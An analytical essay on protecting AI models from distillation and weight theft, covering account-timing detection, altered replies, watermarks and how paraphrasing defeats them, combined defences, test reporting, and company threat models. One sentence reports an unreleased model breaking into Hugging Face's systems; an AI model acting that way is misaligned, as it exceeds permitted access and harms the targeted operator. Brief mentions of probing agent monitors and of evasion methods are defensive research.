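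Timing can reveal more when the provider compares accounts, because software that shares work among accounts leaves a pattern in the times at which requests start and finish. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, used only these times. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked most of the others near the top of a list of up to 3,069 real accounts within 20 minutes. It worked for several common kinds of this software.

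Khilar also tested an attacker who knew every detector. This attacker could always avoid detection by organising its accounts differently. It lost almost no speed by doing this under loose usage limits, but kept only 55 to 61% of its speed under tight limits with few requests running at once. Tight usage limits therefore slowed the attacker even though it knew how the provider looked for it.

Faster bans make a campaign more expensive. If an account costs $20 (an invented figure), the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost $480,000. If bans cut the average from nearly 700 exchanges per account to 50, the same 16 million exchanges would take 320,000 accounts and cost $6.4 million. A rival laboratory could still pay that, but it might not find that many accounts for sale. Skill at training models doesn't help an attacker pass identity checks, which Anthropic has tightened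 for the education, security research and start-up accounts that distillers exploited most.

### Withholding and altering replies

Companies that sell reasoning models typically hide the full reasoning from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This defence works only if the thief lacks the skill to produce equally useful reasoning from what remains visible. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov found in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) that a thief can still use a model's answers to teach a student model to reason much better. Hiding the reasoning mainly adds work for a skilled attacker, and it stops honest customers from checking the reasoning.

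Altering replies only for suspected distillers, as NSA, CISA and FBI advise, shifts the burden from all customers to the few the provider wrongly suspects. Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts and 1,000 distilling ones, and a defence that makes replies 5 percentage points less accurate. If the provider alters every reply, each honest customer loses 5 points. If it alters replies only for accounts flagged by a detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts, the total loss to honest customers falls by a factor of 1,000, but 1,000 of the 1,900 flagged accounts are honest.

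A published error rate may not reveal how many honest customers are affected. Khilar cites a provider that reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its distillation classifiers. If that is a share of honest accounts, the provider could be in the same position as the one in the example. If it is a share of flagged accounts, almost everyone the provider flags is a distiller.

Targeting also gives the provider a reason to alter replies more heavily, since most customers will never see the altered replies. If the loss rose from 5 points to 30, it would still affect the same 1,000 people. The provider could also use a slower method, so the speed advantage of product-of-experts would matter less.

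Customers who lose their accounts know about it, and Anthropic lets them appeal. Between July and December 2025, it received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans of all kinds. Customers who receive subtly worse replies can't appeal because they aren't told, since a warning to them would also warn the distillers. The provider won't learn of its mistakes either, unless its staff review a sample of the flagged accounts.

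Targeted alteration fails if the detector misses the account or the thief can repair the altered replies. If the detector flags 90% of a campaign's traffic and the thief can repair half of the altered replies, the defence spoils only 45% of what the thief collects. Targeting also makes the alteration easier to notice, because a thief with thousands of accounts can compare their replies, and any account that has escaped detection provides unaltered ones.

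Closing the flagged accounts leaves the thief no altered replies to repair, but it immediately reveals which accounts the provider has found. Altering the replies instead may delay that discovery and waste some of the thief's money. Closing the accounts is probably the better choice against an attacker who expects tampering and is good at cleaning data.

### Tracing a stolen model

A provider that can't stop a theft may still be able to prove it later. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling for this purpose. A secret key splits the teacher's vocabulary in half, with a different split after each pair of tokens, and the teacher slightly favours one half. A student trained on the replies picks up the same preference. A proxy model indicates which tokens a student would learn most readily, so the teacher can concentrate its changes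 on those tokens.

To test a suspect model, the provider looks at $n$ places in a text and measures how often the suspect chooses a favoured token. If that share is $g$, the chance that an innocent model would score at least as high is

$$p\;\le\;e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

If the suspect chooses favoured tokens 51% of the time, the bound is about 14% after 10,000 places, which proves little, but less than 0.005% after 50,000.

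In the most realistic test, the provider could only send prompts to the suspect model, which came from a different model family than the proxy. Xu and colleagues detected 55% of the students trained on marked replies, compared with 24% for an older watermark, and flagged none of the 100 unmarked students. They intend the method only for suspected distillers, and the evidence weakens when a student also trains on unmarked replies.

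This fingerprint doesn't depend on a secret method, since the provider can replace the key. However, Xu and colleagues did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes such a test on another watermark for reasoning, in which a language model rewrote the teacher's reasoning before the student trained on it. After moderate rewriting, checks of the student's text caught at most a third of the students, even with a 5% rate of false accusations. The rewriting did not make the students worse at mathematics. The watermark was still in their weights, but finding it required both the weights and the rewritten text, and a provider would rarely have that text.

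*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) concludes, more hopefully, that any change strong enough to hide its watermark would also ruin the reasoning. But it assumes that the thief doesn't know the watermark's wording, and its test used a fairly simple paraphraser. The rewriting in *Watermark Basins* shows that the conclusion doesn't hold for every watermark. *Asking Back* (2026) tests another design only with paraphrased prompts, and lists rewritten replies among the most pressing gaps. Like Brown and colleagues' watermark in the weights, most of these watermarks have faced little serious effort to remove them.

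Evidence of stolen weights can come from the training data instead. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an ownership test for diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The owner keeps part of the training set secret. A judge with access to the suspect model's weights adds noise to these secret pictures and counts how many the model restores unusually well, since a model is better at restoring pictures it trained on. A model that wasn't trained on them should restore about 5 in 5,000 this well, whereas the owner's model did so for about three quarters of the pictures it had trained on.

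Jiang and colleagues assume that the thief has the weights and can modify them, but doesn't have the secret pictures. Fine-tuning the stolen model or adding noise to its weights hardly affected the test. Training a new model on pictures generated by the stolen one defeated the test, which could no longer tell the secret pictures from ones the original model had never seen. The threat model excludes this kind of retraining, but an attacker as capable as the provider could do it easily, and a thief who already has the weights needs no accounts to generate the pictures. Jiang and colleagues do not report how good the new model's pictures were, so it is unclear how much quality a thief would lose by defeating the test this way.

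Detection deters a thief only if it leads to a penalty that the thief expects and cares about. The provider needs access to the suspect model, which it may never get if the thief uses the model only internally. A court or regulator must also accept the evidence and be able to reach the thief's money or customers. A less capable company with foreign customers may have more to lose than a state, which may have little to fear from any court.

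The penalty would also have to be very large. In the earlier example, theft saved the attacker $93 million before any penalty. If the provider detected 55% of thefts and every detection led to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $169 million to remove the gain. If only one detection in ten led to a penalty, that figure would rise to $1.7 billion. Public accusations alone don't seem to have been enough, since Anthropic reported a larger campaign by another firm within months of accusing three firms in February.

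### When layers fail together

A provider that uses several defences at once can estimate their combined strength by multiplying the share of attackers that gets past each, but only if attackers who get past one layer are no more or less likely than others to get past the next. RAND's security levels accordingly call for *independent* layers.

Suppose 100 attackers face an account detector and then altered replies. Each defence lets through 5% of ordinary attackers and 90% of skilled ones.

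| | Ordinary | Skilled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Past the detector | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Past both | 0.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

Each layer by itself would let through 22 of the 100. Multiplying 22% by 22% suggests that about 5 would get past both, but the real number is more than three times as high. The detector removes mostly ordinary attackers, so 18 of the 22 who reach the second layer are skilled. Altering replies stops 78% of all attackers but only about 25% of those who have already got past the detector. The correct calculation is

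$$P(\text{past both})=P(\text{past the first})\times P(\text{past the second}\mid\text{past the first})$$

A provider that assumes a matched attacker should look at the skilled column, where 81% get past both layers. Even that figure assumes that a skilled attacker's chances of beating each layer are independent. If one technique beats both, 90% get past, and the second layer adds nothing. This could easily happen if a provider combined altered replies with a watermark, because rewriting by a language model undid the style changes in *Antidistillation is Cheap* and hid the watermark in *Watermark Basins*.

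A provider that doesn't know how its layers are related can still put an upper limit on the chance that an attacker gets past both. That limit is the smaller of the two separate chances, which is 22% here. Jiang and colleagues apply the same rule to false accusations. Their method requires two tests to agree, so its false accusation rate is at most that of the stricter test, even if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

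One layer may also need another to succeed first. Khilar's timing method starts from accounts that some other alarm has already identified. In the study of prompts, one detector identified 12 to 31% of a campaign's accounts when it fired, which could be enough for the timing method to find many of the rest. But if neither prompts nor payment records reveal any of the accounts, the timing method can't be used.

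Khilar also considered prompts and timing together, and found that one informed attacker could evade both, but it needed a different change for each and the drawbacks added up. The student learned less from ordinary-looking prompts, and under tight usage limits the attacker could also send fewer of them. Against a matched attacker, a second layer of defence is most useful when it creates an obstacle that the method for beating the first layer does not remove. For example, a usage limit is a useful addition to a defence that alters replies, because an attacker who can repair every reply still has to collect them.

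## How the results of a test should be reported

Providers choosing among these defences and regulators assessing how well a company protects its models both rely largely on test results that other people publish. They need to know which attacker a defence works against, on which product, and how much worse it makes the service for honest users, because the claim that it works is of little use without these details.

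### What a full report contains

Libon and colleagues propose that every claim in research on altered replies should state at least the query budget, the data budget and the interface. Interfaces change over time. For example, many providers once returned the model's probabilities along with the text, but later restricted them because they helped thieves.

This minimum leaves out whatever the attacker does on its own machines, which is where a matched attacker differs most from a passive one. A full report would therefore add three things:

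- what the testers knew about the defence, and what the designers kept from them
- who the testers were, how many hours they spent, and which methods they tried, including the ones that failed
- how much computing they used, and which model they started from

In their review of attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found that earlier work had overlooked the model the thief starts from. If that model was trained on similar pictures, the thief has an advantage that doesn't come from the theft. Readers therefore need the student model's score before the theft to tell how much the theft improved it.

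The kind of data the attacker has matters as well as the amount. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish attackers with data like the victim's own, data on the same subject from another source, unrelated data, and no real data. They also describe three measures of success: how accurate the copy is, how often it agrees with the victim (mistakes included), and how often inputs designed to fool the copy also fool the victim. Researchers have combined these kinds of data and measures in so many ways that only a small share of published attacks can be compared.

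A report should also list everything that has to stay secret for the result to hold, and identify which of those secrets the provider could replace after a leak. It should present the protection alongside how much the defence degrades the service for honest users, with both measured at the same setting. Otherwise a designer could quote the protection from the strongest setting and the accuracy from the mildest.

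### "Reduces distillation by 40%"

This claim is ambiguous even before anyone asks about the attacker. Suppose a student scores 25% before the theft and 55% after training on undefended replies. A 40% reduction could mean that its accuracy falls by two fifths, to 33%. It could mean a fall of 40 percentage points, to 15%, in which case the thief would throw the replies away and keep the original student. Or it could mean that the thief's *gain* shrinks by 40%, from 30 points to 18, which leaves the student at 43%. The share of the gain that the thief keeps is easier to interpret:

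$$\text{share kept}=\frac{s_{\text{defended}}-s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{undefended}}-s_{\text{before}}}$$

It is 27% in the first case, zero in the second and 60% in the third.

The original test of antidistillation sampling provides a real claim of this kind. Libon and colleagues summarise its result as a 40% loss for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher, but don't say whether these are relative losses or percentage points. The version below treats them as relative. It uses the original test's models, data and number of calls, and marks invented details.

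> Antidistillation sampling lowered a student's accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) from 55% to 33% (invented). The student scored 25% before the theft (invented). At the same setting, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 72% (invented), and its replies took three times as long to generate (invented). The teacher had 7 billion weights and the student had 3 billion. The attacker made one call for each of 5,231 problems. The interface accepted only a prompt and returned only text. The attacker did not know about the defence and trained on the replies without cleaning them. The attack cost $2,000, mostly in wages (invented). When the attacker cleaned the replies and made twice as many calls, for $5,000 in total, the student reached 46% (invented). The result depends on keeping the proxy model's weights secret (invented). Nobody tested an attacker who knew the method, or a larger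 student (invented).

This takes about 150 words, which would fit in most abstracts. It shows that the stronger attacker kept 70% of the gain and that a rival laboratory might keep more.

### A curve instead of a number

Libon and colleagues ask designers to report results at several points, as researchers already do for altered pictures. The most informative way to arrange them is as a curve of what the attacker gains against what it spends. If $s(a)$ is the student's score under attack $a$, then the gain available for a cost of at most $c$ is

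$$G(c)=\max_{a\,:\,\text{cost}(a)\le c} s(a)\;-\;s_{\text{before}}$$

where $a$ can be any attack the testers tried. The curve never falls, because an attacker with more money can always use a cheaper attack. The table continues the example above, and all its figures are invented.

| Attacker | Cost | Gain without the defence | Gain with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | $2,000 | 30 points | 8 points |
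| Cleans the replies | $3,000 | 30 points | 16 points |
| Also makes twice as many calls | $5,000 | 31 points | 21 points |
| Matches the provider's knowledge and skill | $100,000 | 36 points | 33 points |

The defence removes 73% of the passive attacker's gain but only 8% of the last attacker's. The table also shows how much the defence raises the cost of theft. To gain 30 points, a thief pays $2,000 without the defence and somewhere between $5,000 and $100,000 with it. Another test or two in that range would be more informative about the defence than a more precise figure for the passive attacker.

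The curve should run up to the cost of building a comparable model, but few research groups can afford to test that far. They can still report the part they measured and mark where their testing stopped.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence can't be measured by cost, because it may leak for free or not be for sale at all. Testers can instead draw one curve for an attacker who knows how the defence works and another for one who doesn't. The wider the gap between the curves, the more protection would be lost in a leak.

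### Which way a result can be wrong

An attack that someone has carried out shows the least that a defence leaks, and a proof shows the most, provided that its assumptions hold:

$$\text{best attack tried}\;\le\;\text{best attack possible}\;\le\;\text{proved limit}$$

The check on outgoing replies that Rinberg and colleagues proposed limits a 500-token reply to 50 bits of stolen data at one setting. If the best attack anyone has tried gets 8 bits through (an invented figure), the most an attacker could steal per reply is between 8 and 50 bits. Reporting only the 8 may make the defence look better than it is, while reporting only the 50 may make it look worse. The leak could exceed 50 bits if an assumption behind that limit fails, for example because the intruder also controls the logs.

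When the result is a time or a price, it is instead an upper bound on what a thief would need. If the best attack in the test takes 100 days, a thief under the same conditions needs *at most* 100 days, so a provider would be wrong to report "at least 100 days".

Chance can raise or lower a test result, but picking the best of many attacks biases it upward. The programming test in *DistillGuard* has 164 problems. On a test of that size, the score of a student model that is right half the time has a standard error of about 4 points. If ten equally good attacks had independent errors, the highest score would be about 6 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this bias by running the winning attack again on new problems.

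### Which attackers providers say they can stop

Companies rarely publish security tests in this form, but some name the attackers they have in mind, Anthropic most explicitly. The stronger of its two tiers of protection, ASL-3, aims to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies from stealing weights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report placed three groups out of scope: state programmes that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new attacks, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that defending against states with such abilities, or against these insiders, would take more investment in security than it had made.

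A list of exclusions like this is a threat model, which is more useful than a general promise of strong security. It excludes states and well-placed insiders, the two attackers most likely to know or match what the provider can do, and includes ordinary rivals. A rival laboratory with its government's help could be counted as either excluded or included.

Anthropic's exclusion of insiders is unclear. One passage excludes sophisticated insiders *or* people with persistent access to systems that process the weights. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have such access or can request it for a limited time, so an employee with no special skill can count as sophisticated. Neither passage makes clear whether staff at a cloud company that runs the model are insiders.

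Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025. Before then, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, the weapons scenarios that worry the company involve many people using an unguarded model, and a trick for getting past the safeguards is more likely than a theft to make that possible. Second, few employees could steal the model. The second reason seems weak, because one employee who published the weights would give everybody an unguarded model.

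A larger change came in February 2026. GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, which should stop many intelligence agencies. Its own plan for such models is protection at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover targeted state attacks. Anthropic acknowledges this gap and says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

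The recommendation also depends on which companies are bound by a credible safety regime. Anthropic would set the level by the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by one, and companies inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Signing an agreement could therefore remove an attacker as capable as the provider from the threat model, even though its capability had not changed.

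The exclusions were still in place in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of Anthropic's report, the company says that no leading developer can yet stop the excluded attackers, and it expects weight theft to become more attractive as distillation gets harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to leaving states out of scope because Anthropic now has an internal model more capable than any it has released. The objection has some force, since the loss from a theft has grown and Anthropic still prepares for the same attacker.

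Anthropic's statements about distillation have moved in the opposite direction. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, saying they did not yet have dangerous abilities. The August 2026 report defines a successful attack as one in which the thief collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model gets better at coding, hacking or biology tasks that Anthropic considers high-risk.

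To test its defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its live service, in which summaries replaced the model's reasoning and some of the text it writes between uses of tools. The summaries clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology. The commentator describes this as close to a test against a passive attacker. Anthropic also acknowledges that the defences are "not yet highly robust" against an attacker who deliberately tries to get around them, but it gives no measurement for that case.

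The commentator also mentions that the defences covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and that a bug weakened one of them on part of the service for a few days after launch. A single result would not show either detail. An attacker needs only one such gap, so a report should state which products a defence covers and since when.

OpenAI has been less specific. The April 2025 version of its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, promises not to deploy highly capable models until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and to use threat models that take its safeguards into account. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's response, lists several wishes, including a discussion of which attackers OpenAI does and does not plan to withstand, as in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI can write such a statement, since it published one for its misuse tests of gpt-oss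 after METR asked.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a chapter on security. OpenAI describes the framework as a response to specific regulatory obligations. By August it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to two events: OpenAI found that its coming Astra system might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

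In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Each level tells readers which attackers it should stop. For instance, SL2 should stop a professional hacker working alone but isn't expected to stop a criminal group. These are recommendations for the whole field, so they don't show which attackers Google can stop today.

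The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models who sign its safety and security chapter to set a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections should stop. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all done so. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The Code doesn't mention states, which leaves companies some discretion over whether to include them. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 may also be compatible with the Code, because ASL-3 does cover unsophisticated ones.

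### Publishing results without helping thieves

A detailed report could help thieves. A thief who reads that a defence fails after 10,000 calls knows how many to pay for, and one who reads which cleaning method worked can skip the others. Anthropic has acted on this concern. In its August report, it withheld the specific weaknesses in the monitoring of its own AI agents, partly to keep them out of the data that future models learn from. It also redacted caveats on six of its ten listed protections for weights, without identifying the six. The February list marked only one redaction, but Anthropic may have written down more weaknesses since then rather than become more secretive.

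Kerckhoffs's principle answers part of the objection to publishing details, since a defence that fails when its method becomes known was already weak. The principle doesn't cover a flaw that the provider has found but not yet repaired. In that case, the provider can publish the attacker's assumed strength and the overall result first, and the details after the repair. OpenAI described the flaw behind the July campaign after fixing it. And setting a fixed date for publishing the details would keep the provider from postponing them indefinitely. The provider could also publish a hash of the full report on the first day, so that readers could later check that nobody had edited it.

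A provider can't fix a flaw in a defence on weights it has already released, so waiting wouldn't make the details any safer to publish. A confidential audit suits these cases better than delayed publication.

METR has shown that such an audit is possible. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where nonpublic evidence influenced its conclusions. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Neither exercise tested whether a thief could steal the weights.

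Anthropic's rules for a full outside review are strong as written. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see everything except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold, and they publish their findings, including whether the report's redactions were justified. But such a review is required only when a report covers models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. Anthropic's own leadership and governing bodies decide whether both conditions apply. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

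The simplest option is to publish how strong the mock attacker was without revealing its methods. OpenAI's critic suggested statements of the form "we got competent red-teamers to try attack X and they failed", but readers would have to take the word "competent" on trust. A more informative statement, with invented details, would be "Five engineers who train large models for a living spent six weeks and $2 million, knew the method, and recovered 60% of the gain". This would let readers place the test on the curve while giving a thief almost no help.
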